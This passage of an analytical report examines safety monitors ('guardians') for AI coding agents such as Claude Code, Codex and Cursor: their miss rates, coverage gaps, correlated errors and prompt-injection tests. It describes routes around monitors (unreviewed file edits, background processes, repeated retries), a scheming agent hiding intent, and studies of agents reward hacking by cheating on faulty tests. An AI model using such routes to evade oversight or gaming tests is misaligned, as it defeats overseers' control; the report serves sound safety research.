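These losses overstate the effect of missing explanations, because seven of the tasks were impossible under the limits with or without an explanation. The study also did not include a version in which the agents received reasons. Agents responded differently to the same limits. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, but its cost rose the most. Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest drop in success rate, and its cost rose by 21%.

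Letting an agent try again also gives it more chances to get a dangerous action past the guardian. If each of three variations had an independent 17% chance of slipping through, the chance that at least one did would be about 43%. Real attempts are not independent, since a guardian that recognizes the danger once will often recognize it again, but its verdicts do vary. Both tools therefore limit repeated refusals:

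- **Claude Code** pauses auto mode after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and asks the user about each action. Once the user approves one, auto mode resumes.
- **Codex** ends the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last fifty reviews.

An approved request resets Codex's count of consecutive denials, so an agent that mixes harmless requests with forbidden ones would trigger only the second limit.

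Automated runs have no user to ask. In March, Anthropic ended such runs when they reached the limit on blocked actions. The current version still blocks the action but lets the agent keep working. An overnight job can then continue despite a series of mistaken blocks, but an agent pursuing a forbidden outcome can also keep trying.

Users can overrule a refusal in either tool. In Claude Code, they can pick the action from a list of recent blocks and let the agent retry it. Codex has a similar list, but the permission covers only one retry of that exact action. The retry goes back to the reviewer along with the user's approval, and the reviewer can still deny it if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

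### General models and trained guards

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI describes its guardian as a model trained from scratch to judge actions. Anthropic's auto mode uses a general-purpose Claude model with special instructions. OpenAI gave its reviewer a separate model name, `codex-auto-review`, in a change dated 16 April 2026 that only replaced one model name with another. Vaughan (2026), in *Purpose-Built Agent Models*, sees the change as part of a wider move towards specialized models. The new name may be only a label, however, since two weeks later Trębacz and colleagues still described the reviewer as GPT-5.4 Thinking with low reasoning effort.

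Two models from 2026 show the benefits of specialization. TypeSafe's Jev 1.14 missed only 1.8% of rule violations in Beno's tests, and DreamGuard needs only about 25 milliseconds per check. However, both models' good results came from favorable tests, and DreamGuard's detection rate fell on benchmarks it had not trained on.

A user can give a general model a new rule in a sentence, with no retraining. A guardian built on a general model also benefits from each new release. OpenAI found that more powerful models were better at recognizing both risk and the user's intent. A trained guard is more attractive when speed matters most, or when the dangers are stable enough for developers to collect thousands of examples.

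Cursor, the coding tool in the PocketOS incident, uses small general models for its guardian, which is also called Auto-review. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the model has to be fast because the agent waits for its decision. They expected less reasoning to make it faster, but a model that struggled to understand the policy sometimes took longer and used more tokens to reach a worse answer. A small model with enough reasoning worked better. The guardian can also open files before it decides, so when the agent proposes `python script.py`, it can read the script.

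Gomes and McPeak tested the guardian on 6,122 labeled actions from about 12 hours of the company's own sessions, plus synthetic dangerous ones. They ran the same cases repeatedly. If a case passed six times and failed four, they took this as a sign that the policy was unclear and rewrote it. In use, the guardian blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of conversations include at least one interruption for the user. These figures show that the guardian seldom disturbs people, but without a published miss rate, readers can't tell how much danger it catches.

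### Tokens and delay

A guardian adds a model call, and the agent usually has to wait for it. Each of auto mode's own checks sends part of the transcript along with the proposed action. Splitting the check into two stages limits the added computation. In Anthropic's sample of ordinary calls, 91.5% needed only a one-token answer from the first stage. When the second stage runs, it reuses nearly all of the first stage's prompt, which the provider has already processed and stored, so the added computation is mainly reasoning.

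Anthropic has since moved many of the checks to its servers, where they run as part of the agent's own model requests rather than as separate calls. If the server returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action. When Claude Code still sends separate requests for checks, they count toward token usage on Enterprise plans and pay-per-use accounts. In Codex, each review also adds to the user's usage.

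Cursor runs its guardian over the agent's existing connection, because a separate one would add a round trip before every reviewed action. All three companies also avoid most of the delay by not reviewing routine actions. OpenAI advises users who see too many reviews to adjust the sandbox, for example by adding a folder that the agent often needs, before making the reviewer more permissive.

The companies describe these delays but do not give them in seconds. As a rough guide, a language model took more than a second to return a verdict in Yang's tests of AgentTrust. At two seconds per review, the 720 reviews in OpenAI's snapshot would add 24 minutes to 10,000 actions. This is a small delay for a long unattended task, but a developer watching the screen may notice each pause.

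### Which tools have a guardian

During 2026, guardians went from an option to the normal setting in two of the most popular coding tools:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Anthropic launches auto mode as an option in Claude Code |
| April | OpenAI releases Auto-review in Codex |
| 29 May | Cursor makes its own Auto-review the recommended default |
| 14 August | Auto mode becomes the default for new Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans |
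| Late October | Anthropic begins making auto mode the default in most other Claude apps on those plans |
| By mid-November | Auto mode is the default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan |

The last date comes from version numbers. Anthropic extended the default to every plan in version 2.1.283. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) records version 2.1.246 on 26 August and version 2.1.322 on 12 November, so the change came between those dates. Some sessions still start with manual approval, including most automated runs and sessions at organizations that use Anthropic's settings for health data.

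According to OpenAI's guide from June, Codex sends approval requests to the user unless somebody turns Auto-review on. By the end of April, sessions with Auto-review accounted for most of the tokens that OpenAI's staff used in the Codex desktop app. The company's internal setup also requires a sandbox, limits network access to approved destinations and logs the reviewer's decisions for the security team (OpenAI, 2026).

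Cursor introduced its guardian five weeks after the PocketOS deletion. Cursor's *Run Modes* explains that commands on the user's approved list run immediately, others run in a sandbox where possible, and the guardian reviews the rest. The guardian currently uses Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 as a fallback. The request that deleted PocketOS's volume needed network access, so with the default settings it would probably have reached this guardian, but it is unknown whether the guardian would have blocked it.

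Unlike the other two, Cursor lets its agent submit a blocked action to the user for approval if the agent still considers it sensible. Cursor also accepts instructions for the guardian from a file in the project's folder. Anthropic avoids this because a repository could include a file that loosens the rules.

Alibaba's Qwen Code has a guardian much like Anthropic's. *Auto Mode*, part of its documentation, describes a second reasoning stage that can overturn a block from the first, and a rule that suspends broad permissions while the mode is on. The guardian runs on whichever fast model the user has chosen, or on the agent's own model if the user hasn't chosen one, so its quality can vary greatly between users of the same version of Qwen Code.

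## Which actions reach the guardian

James Anderson's 1972 study of computer security for the US Air Force described a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use a file, device or other resource. Anderson set three requirements for it: the system must invoke it every time, it must be tamper-proof, and it must be small enough to analyze and test completely. Today's guardians do not fully meet any of these requirements.

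A guardian that relies on a language model fails the size requirement, because nobody can inspect a large neural network and establish what it will decide about every possible command. The code that holds an action until a verdict arrives can be small enough to verify, but developers have to measure the error rate of the verdicts.

Protection against tampering is better. Claude Code runs on the developer's machine, so an agent could try to edit the settings that control its own guardian. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, edits to protected files and folders, including Claude Code's settings, go to the guardian even if the user's rules would allow them. By default, the guardian also blocks changes to session transcripts and does not trust a remote repository that the agent added during the session. But if the guardian wrongly approved a change to its own settings,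 later checks could be weaker. Claude Code has a restricted mode that avoids this by not letting the guardian approve any edits to protected paths.

The remaining requirement, that the system invokes the check every time, is a matter of coverage.

### A stress test of auto mode

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji and colleagues ran AmPermBench's 128 deliberately vague requests in Claude Code with auto mode on. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 state-changing actions. Claude Opus labeled each action by comparing it with the reference answer. A person checked 50 of these labels and agreed with 44.

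| Actions | Number | Out of scope | Out of scope and allowed | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged by the guardian | 160 | 91 | 64 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| File edits inside the project, never judged | 93 | 51 | 51 | 100% | 0% |
| All | 253 | 142 | 115 | 81.0% | 19.8% |

File edits inside the project made up 36.8% of actions, and the guardian never received them. Many of these edits had the same effect as a command the guardian would have reviewed. When the agent could not find the usual command for deleting stored objects, it deleted their entries from `objects.json`, the file where the test environment listed its objects. It was not trying to evade the guardian.

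The overall miss rate depends on both coverage and judgment:

Overall miss rate = 1 − (share of out-of-scope actions that reach the guardian × share of those that it blocks)

The overall miss rate here is 1 − (91/142 × 27/91), or 81.0%. If the guardian had received every action and judged the edits as well as it judged the rest, it would still have missed about 70%. If it had received the same actions and judged them perfectly, it would have missed 36%. Poor judgment therefore contributed more to the miss rate in this test than poor coverage did.

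Auto mode only slightly increased the share of tasks that the agent completed safely, from 29.7% with all permission checks off to 32.8%.

Ji and colleagues say their result does not contradict Anthropic's published 17% miss rate, because the two tests used very different actions. Anthropic's 52 cases were accidental oversteps in real sessions, while AmPermBench deliberately places permitted and forbidden targets next to each other, often without stating the rule that separates them. In one task, the agent may cancel `job-dev-4812-a` but not `job-dev-4812-s`. The 70.3% is the closer comparison with Anthropic's 17%, since both cover only actions that the guardian judged, but neither figure gives the miss rate for an ordinary developer.

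The share of unreviewed actions is also specific to the test. Real cloud storage is on a provider's servers, so editing a local list would not delete anything there. The problem is more realistic for teams that keep server configurations or data pipelines as project files, where an edit can change a live system once it is applied.

### Coverage since April

Ordinary edits inside the project still skip the guardian, except for edits to protected paths. These paths include several kinds of file that other programs run automatically, such as shell startup files and scripts that Git runs before a commit. A file like `objects.json` is not protected, so an agent could still take the route used in the stress test.

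In version 2.1.222, Anthropic extended the guardian's coverage to messages that one agent sends to another. In an optional feature called Code Mode, the agent writes a program that makes several tool calls, and the guardian reviews the program once but not the individual calls.

By default, the guardian also does not review commands that Claude Code recognizes as deleting a critical folder, such as the user's home directory. A fixed check handles these. In a terminal session, it asks the user and denies the command if nobody responds within two minutes. Anthropic warns that this check can miss some commands.

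Yang and colleagues later ran the same 128 tasks on a newer version of Claude Code but counted only actions that reached the guardian. Their miss rate of 54% is therefore comparable with the 70.3% rather than the 81.0%, although the agent and the guardian were both newer models. Their result provides no evidence about edits.

### Comparing a control's records with the operating system's

The stress test took its actions from the agent's own log. A program that the agent starts can do things that never appear there. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, measure coverage against records from the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every file access and network connection. They list 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, and eight arrangements of controls. Their method has two stages. They first analyze a control's source code to predict which paths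 it can check, and then test it:

1. They set up the control with a real agent program and confirm that it refuses a forbidden test action. Without this step, a control that had not finished starting would appear to miss everything.
2. They replay 15 fixed actions through the agent program. No language model is involved, so every run is the same.
3. A separate sensor records what happens in the kernel.
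4. They compare the two sets of records. Each action counts as checked, bypassed (it ran without a check) or prevented (something other than the control's policy stopped it, such as a network filter).

The agent programs were Pi and OpenClaw. Two of the controls, Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and agentgateway, sit between an agent and its tool servers. The others included Pi's built-in permission checks and ActPlane, which works inside the kernel. Seven of the 15 actions were calls to tool servers. The other eight wrote files, started processes, read credentials or opened network connections directly.

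| Position of the control | Paths it should be able to check | Result in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway for tool servers reached over the web | 1 of 15 | Checked only the web-based tool calls |
| Gateway for all tool servers, with direct network access blocked | 3 of 15 | Checked all 7 tool calls; the network block prevented 2 other actions |
| Agent program's own permission checks | 5 of 15 | Checked all 7 tool calls and none of the other 8 actions |
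| Kernel | 13 of 15 | Checked 7 of the other 8 actions and none of the tool calls |

Adding a gateway to the agent program's own checks did not increase coverage, because both checked the same tool calls. A kernel control covers different actions, so combining it with tool-call checks would have covered 14 of the 15 actions, but none of the eight arrangements did this. The kernel control also has much less information for judging an action. It can detect that a process opened a file, but cannot determine which tool call caused this or what the user had asked for.

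According to Toyoda and colleagues' analysis, five of the 15 paths escape every control outside the kernel. One is a background process that keeps running after the command that started it finishes, and another is a job that the agent submits to a scheduler. Most of the products they classified use the positions with narrow coverage.

The tests covered only four of the 15 paths, so the analysis of the other 11 is a prediction. Some of it looks too pessimistic. For example, it lists Claude Code's file-editing tools among the operations that only a kernel control can check, but Claude Code sends some edits to its guardian. The researchers did not test Claude Code's guardian or Codex's. They also count an action as "checked" if the control evaluated it, even if the control made the wrong decision.

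### Steps that are harmless one at a time

Even a guardian that received every action could miss harm spread over several of them. Learned models such as DreamGuard address this problem. For example, an agent might write a script that deletes old records and run it ten minutes later. Writing the script changes nothing in the database, and the command that runs it doesn't show that it deletes anything. Auto mode's guardian can catch the deletion because it receives the earlier tool call that wrote the script.

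That works only if the agent wrote the script during the session. A program that already existed can hide its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases in which auto mode allowed exactly the command the user had requested. In one, a compiled deployment tool also overwrote a source file, and in the other, a database migration also dropped three tables. The paper proposes a guardian that receives a report of the command's effects in a sandbox. In both cases, the report contained enough evidence to block the command.

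The harmful step can also happen outside the session. If an agent edits the file that tells a build server what to run, the edit may skip review, and the server runs the new instructions after the agent pushes the change. Claude Code's guardian therefore checks commits and pushes for changes that would leak sensitive data when they run or make a deployment more exposed. That rule does not mention build steps that delete data.

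### Work handed to subagents

Work handed to a subagent can look authorized when it isn't. If a user asks the main agent to clean up old branches, and the main agent tells a subagent to delete every remote branch older than 90 days, the subagent's transcript contains a specific deletion request that the user never made.

Claude Code's guardian checks a subagent's task at the start, each of its actions as it would the main agent's, and its work at the end. Anthropic added the final check because a subagent with a harmless task can come across planted instructions along the way. The actions have already run by the final check, so the first check is the most important. If the guardian wrongly approves the task, it can treat that task as the user's permission in later checks. The first check is also hard to get right, because the guardian has only a description of the work, not the exact commands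 or targets.

Permissions can also spread between agents. In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) studied whether Claude Code carries out the action the user approved, and found that a subagent could act on an approval given to the main agent. Wang's remedy is a signed token that records who gave the approval, which agent and session received it, the tool and arguments it covers, and when it expires. In replays of the recorded runs, the token stopped every such case. However, some users may want an approval to cover subagents, and Wang acknowledges choosing the stricter reading for the study.

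### Changes between the check and the run

A target can change after the guardian has checked it, for instance if a colleague pushes new work to a branch just after the guardian approves its deletion. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a similar flaw in early versions of Claude Code, which could run a project's code before the user had said whether to trust it. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.111.

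An approval can also fail to cover all of an action's effects, even if nothing changes between the approval and the action. Wang writes the effects of an action as E(c, σ), where c is the command and σ is the state of the environment, including any scripts that run automatically. A guardian that reads only c can't determine E. In Wang's example, the user has approved `git commit -m "wip"`, but the repository contains a script that adds all changed files to every commit. The agent runs exactly the approved command, and the commit includes a scratch file that the user never meant to share.

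This happened in 9 of 20 runs (45%), with no attacker involved. Wang had planted the script, so that rate doesn't measure how often it happens in real projects. The signed token made no significant difference, because the command, agent and session all matched the approval.

One remedy is to limit what an approved action can do while it runs. When Claude Code runs a command in its sandbox, the agent lists the network addresses the command needs, and the guardian reviews the list with the command. Approval opens those addresses for that command only, so a hidden script could not contact any others. Claude Code can also deny an action if an add-on has changed its input since the review.

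### Reviewing everything or only the boundary

Reviewing every action would close some of these gaps, but it would add considerable delay and more mistaken blocks. The guardian in *Shall We Approve?* takes a median of 3.2 seconds per decision. At that speed, reviewing all 10,000 actions in OpenAI's snapshot would add almost nine hours of waiting, compared with 38 minutes for the 720 that Codex did review. It would also produce about 40 mistaken blocks instead of 3, assuming the 0.4% false-block rate that Anthropic first measured. These figures are rough, and routine edits are probably easier to judge than the average command.

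The false-block rate can also be much higher on other tasks. Yang and colleagues found that, on banking and messaging tasks containing planted instructions, the guardians in Claude Code and Qwen Code blocked about 12% and 13% of authorized actions, while Codex's guardian blocked 0.7%.

Reviewing more actions also helps little if the guardian judges them badly. In the same study, Codex's guardian reviewed commands that changed something even when they stayed inside the sandbox, and it still approved 93% of the out-of-scope actions in the operations tasks.

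Codex normally reviews few actions other than requests to cross the sandbox boundary. This is faster, but it relies on the sandbox to limit what the agent does inside it. A sandbox does not protect files the agent is allowed to change. Anthropic notes that a sandboxed command can still delete the working folder, including any work not saved elsewhere.

The boundary can also fail. Rashidi cites a benchmark in which capable models found and exploited known weaknesses that researchers had put into containers, a common kind of sandbox. A real flaw disclosed in 2024 in runc, a program that many container systems use, let a container reach the host computer's files.

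An action's possible effects are a better basis for deciding whether to review it than the tool that performs it. In the stress test, deleting an object with a shell command would have triggered a review, but removing the same object by editing a file did not. A team can correct some of this itself by keeping live configuration and credentials out of the folder the agent may edit freely. If the files must stay there, a rule in Claude Code can require the user's approval before the agent edits them.

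## Whether the guardian fails when the agent fails

A dangerous action that reaches the guardian gets through only if the agent's own judgment fails and the guardian also fails to block it. The guardian adds less protection if it tends to fail in the same cases as the agent.

Two checks fail independently if a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other. Suppose an agent meets 1,000 situations that could lead it to take a dangerous action, and it tries to take that action in 100 of them. Suppose the guardian also misses 10% of dangerous actions. If the failures are independent, the guardian misses 10 of the 100, so 1% of the situations end in damage. If the guardian has the same blind spots as the agent, it misses all 100, and the damage rate stays at 10%.

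Most pairs of checks fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two models that judge the same claims. It works for any two checks with miss rates m₁ and m₂:

Both miss = m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁)) × √(m₂(1 − m₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two checks' misses, and it is 0 if the misses are independent. For two checks that each miss 10% of dangerous actions, the formula simplifies to 1% + 9% × ρ. At a correlation of 0.3, 3.7% of dangerous actions get past both checks, nearly four times the 1% that would if the misses were independent.

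### A person and a guardian together

The counts from Anthropic's tester study make it possible to calculate how much a person would add to auto mode:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Auto mode alone missed 116 commands (11.0%). Auto mode and the testers together missed 110 (10.4%). If their misses had been independent, the combination would have missed about 9.5%.

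Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, so they helped least where the guardian failed. Perhaps some commands had fewer visible signs of danger. The correlation between the testers' misses and auto mode's is weak, at about 0.09, and the larger problem is that testers seldom refused anything. Even if their misses had been independent of auto mode's, testers would have lowered the miss rate by only 1.5 percentage points. An attentive developer working on their own project might lower it much more.

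### Language models make similar mistakes

If the agent and the guardian are both language models, they will probably make some of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of several hundred models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

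Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend among 130 models, whose mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. They also had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to its own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models marked a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model from Meta right 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%). The study shows a correlation but does not establish that similarity causes the favoritism.

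Adding more models does not solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to decide how one sentence relates to another, for instance whether it follows from it or contradicts it. The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth is

Effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. A panel of any size with that correlation would be equivalent to at most 2.6. Human annotators counted as between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes across three sets of questions, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain the result. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

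Average correlations can also understate how often every check fails at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 15 leading models were all wrong on about 3% of questions. A standard calculation from the correlations between pairs of models predicted 0.1% to 0.5%. The gap remained when the pool included only one model from each company.

### A guardian from the agent's own family

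Claude Code normally uses one Claude model to review another, and Codex pairs two OpenAI models. The obvious remedy for shared failures would be a guardian from a different company. In Cursor, for example, a small Google model can review an agent that runs on Claude.

Choosing a guardian from a different model family than the agent's probably helps less than it seems. Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 models with public weights, using simple classifiers on each model's internal activity to tell whether it treated a claim as true. With one type of classifier, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

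A guardian's miss rate can easily matter more than its family. Applying those two correlations to guardians is only an illustration, but if the agent's judgment and a guardian from the same family each miss 10% of dangerous actions, with a correlation of 0.36, then 4.2% get through. A guardian from another family with the same miss rate would reduce this to 3.3%. If that guardian missed 15%, however, 4.3% would get through, slightly more than with the guardian from the agent's family.

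These studies used quiz questions, sentence pairs and factual claims, so they don't show how often two models misjudge the same shell command. Model family is also an imperfect predictor of shared failures. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) found some that common lineage did not explain, and linked them to judges endorsing too many answers.

A better way to choose a guardian is to test candidates on dangerous actions that the agent itself has proposed. The miss rate then reflects any blind spots the guardian and agent share. Anthropic's 17% miss rate does this because it was measured on real overeager actions by the company's own agents. Tests on invented actions or another model's mistakes can leave out these shared blind spots.

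Khullar and colleagues showed that such a substitute can mislead. Claude Sonnet 4 distinguished working code from broken code almost perfectly when another model had written it, even if the conversation presented the code as Sonnet's own. It was less accurate when rating code it had just written. A developer who tested only on the other model's code would have missed this drop in accuracy.

### Missing facts and shared sources

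Two very different models will make the same mistake if both lack the same fact. In Yang, Zhou and colleagues' tests, most out-of-scope actions broke only unstated rules, which neither the agent nor any company's guardian could have known.

A false statement, such as the claim in Anthropic's security exercises that there was no internet access, can also mislead both the agent and its guardian. To catch the mistake, the guardian would need evidence that doesn't depend on that statement.

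*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) also supports using different sources of evidence. In that study, the monitors that approved fraudulent payments were the ones that had read the same corrupted source. Adding a rule engine, which persuasive text cannot influence, helped.

Checks that work in different ways can miss different failures. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) compared a language-model judge with a monitor that does not use a language model. The judge caught every case of an agent drifting from its goal but only 18% of cases of corrupted context. The other monitor caught all the corrupted contexts but was generally poor at noticing false information in what an agent wrote. In the branch example, a query that lists who last changed each branch could complement a language-model guardian in the same way, because it doesn't depend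 on a guess by the agent or the guardian.

### Hostile text that reaches both

A prompt injection can cause both the agent and the guardian to fail if both read the planted text. Anthropic withholds tool outputs from its guardian partly for this reason, while OpenAI's reviewer reads them.

Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test both products in July 2026. The test had 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, and Trajectory Labs ran each one 10 times per model, for 720 attempts per model. An attack counted as successful if it would have led to irreversible harm outside the test, such as a data leak or financial fraud.

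| | Attacks that succeeded with the guardian on | Attacks that succeeded with permission checks off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The result for Claude Code is impressive, but it provides little evidence about auto mode. With permission checks off, fewer than one attack in a thousand succeeded, so the agents resisted almost every attack without a guardian. The 720 attempts also repeated only 72 scenarios, so they are weaker evidence than 720 different attacks would be.

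The Codex result is more informative about shared failure. The success rate with Auto-review was 31% of the rate without it. If the reviewer had missed only 0.7% of the attacks that deceived the agent, as it did in OpenAI's prompt-injection test, about 0.1% of attempts would have succeeded. The text that deceived the agent may also have deceived the reviewer, these attacks may have been harder than OpenAI's, or some harmful actions may never have reached the reviewer. The published percentages aren't enough to tell which of these explains the difference.

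The figures don't show which product is safer now. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the figures. Trajectory Labs also used its own browser connection for both products, so the test left out the protections in each company's browser tools. The attacks had been optimized against an older Claude model, which if anything should have made the test harder for Claude.

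Willison wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's result. Later in August, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) described an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who reported that it succeeded 80% of the time with auto mode on. The attack shows that a score of zero on one test doesn't mean no attack can succeed. But one attack chosen because it works doesn't give an overall success rate, and this one wasn't a typical prompt injection, because the agent never followed planted instructions. In a few runs, the agent noticed the compromise and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the cleanup.

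Outside testing can also find weaknesses in time to fix them. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the pilot that led Anthropic to strengthen auto mode. The changes cut the miss rate on Apollo's attacks from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that the 7% is not a miss rate for ordinary use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. Apollo Research plans to repeat such tests when developers release new monitors or when agents become riskier. This makes sense because a changed agent can make new kinds of mistakes that an unchanged guardian misses.

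### An agent that hides its intent

Shared failure would be more serious if the agent deliberately pursued a forbidden goal. The agent could choose actions it expected the guardian to allow, so the guardian's average miss rate would no longer measure the risk. A guardian that blocked 99% of dangerous actions would offer little protection against an agent that could reliably find the other 1%.

Trębacz and colleagues write that OpenAI's guardian, Auto-review, "should not be understood as a mechanism for protecting against model scheming", which means a model strategically hiding its aims. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do the damage inside the sandbox, where most actions go unreviewed. They recommend additional monitoring, including of the model's reasoning. They also do not expect this kind of system to provide firm guarantees, because people and AI systems found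 ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands in their tests.

### Whether the agent becomes less careful

So far the guardian has had no effect on what the agent proposes. But an agent might check its work less if it expects something else to catch mistakes. The damage that gets through depends on both:

Damaging actions = dangerous actions proposed × miss rate

If the guardian misses 17% of dangerous actions, the agent would have to propose almost six times as many to cancel out the guardian's benefit. If it misses 70%, as Ji and colleagues found on deliberately vague requests, an increase of about 43% would be enough.

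Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied a related effect, diffusion of responsibility, in which members of a group each do less to prevent a problem than they would alone. They compared single Claude agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. In one task, the agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were asked to catch nearly every case and keep costs down, but could not fully do both.

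The share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower with software built by teams of Claude Mythos Preview agents than with software built by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. Teams were less likely to test the finished system, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. Across the models, these three behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. In a second task, building a news recommender, the gaps were smaller and the behaviors explained less of them.

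In some teams, reviewers had to approve each piece of work before its author could mark it finished. These reviewers were the part of the study most like a guardian, but they did not reliably close the gap, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Teams did best with both a written safety specification and a safety lead who was responsible for the whole system and could change any part of it.

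This setup resembles a guardian only in limited ways. The reviewers judged pieces of software, not commands about to run, and the programmers had narrow assignments that gave them a reason to ignore the whole task. A coding agent with a guardian usually has the whole task. Srinivasan and colleagues also tested only Claude models. A direct test would give the same agent the same tasks with and without a guardian, and count the dangerous actions it proposed before any verdict came back.

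A guardian's verdicts might also influence the agent's later behavior. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking an explicit rule. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. On a new problem in the same conversation, the rates were 70% for agents that had seen an accepted cheat and 32% for those that had not.

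If a guardian's approval works like that acceptance, one wrong approval could encourage further violations in the same session. Agents in the experiments often cited the acceptance as their reason for copying the cheat. But a guardian usually just lets an allowed command run without labeling it as endorsed, and cheating on a faulty test is quite different from deleting somebody's data.

Another of Vaid's experiments is closer to a guardian setup because an AI reviewer judged each submission. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them (34%) cheated anyway. Blocking an action may therefore not be enough if other agents can still read how it was done. In Claude Code and Codex, a refusal normally goes back to the agent that proposed the action, so this risk matters most for teams of agents that share a log or a code repository.

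These effects vary greatly between models. Vaid ran most of the experiments on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

### Whether the user becomes less careful

Most users already pay little attention to single commands. If people in the tester study had stopped looking altogether, the joint miss rate would have risen only from 10.4% to 11.0%. Many users were also reducing their own review before auto mode became the default. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without their approval, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

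A greater risk is that users hand over more work because they trust the guardian. Nuro, a self-driving technology company, uses auto mode for research agents that work overnight. In the tester study, manual approval let dangerous commands through at 7.8 times the rate of auto mode. At those rates, a user who switched to auto mode could let the agent propose nearly eight times as many dangerous commands before more got through than under manual approval. Total damage would pass its earlier level sooner if the user also gave the agent access to more valuable systems, because each missed command would do more damage.

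Users might also stop paying attention to the agent's plans, where their review still makes a difference. A guardian that reviews single commands is a poor substitute for a person who notices that the whole approach is wrong.

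## How reliable a guardian must be for high-stakes systems

The more valuable the systems an agent can reach, the fewer harmful actions their owner can accept the guardian missing. Hospitals and power grids are the hardest cases because a missed action there could injure people.

### When danger is rare

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of the actions a guardian reviews is dangerous. This base rate is an assumption, and the real one depends on the agent, its tasks and its tools. Suppose also that the guardian has the error rates Anthropic first published for auto mode, a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false-block rate. A million reviewed actions would then include 100 dangerous ones, of which the guardian blocks 83 and misses 17. It would also block about 4,000 of the 999,900 acceptable ones. Other base rates give different results:

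| Assumed share of dangerous actions | Correct blocks | Misses | False blocks | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 830 | 170 | 3,996 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 83 | 17 | 4,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8 | 2 | 4,000 | 0.2% |

In the middle case, about 49 out of 50 blocks would be false alarms. If a person had to review every block, approval fatigue would soon return. Claude Code and Codex avoid most of these reviews by sending blocks back to the agent.

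Misses also add up over time. If a guardian with miss rate m faces k separate dangerous actions, and its misses are independent,

Chance of at least one miss = 1 − (1 − m)^k

With a 17% miss rate, the chance that a guardian misses at least one of ten dangerous actions is about 84%. The chance would be lower if the ten were variations on one action. At the assumed base rate, an organization whose guardian reviews 1,000 actions a day would reach ten dangerous ones in about 100 days. Keeping the chance of any miss among those ten below 1% would require a miss rate of about 0.1%.

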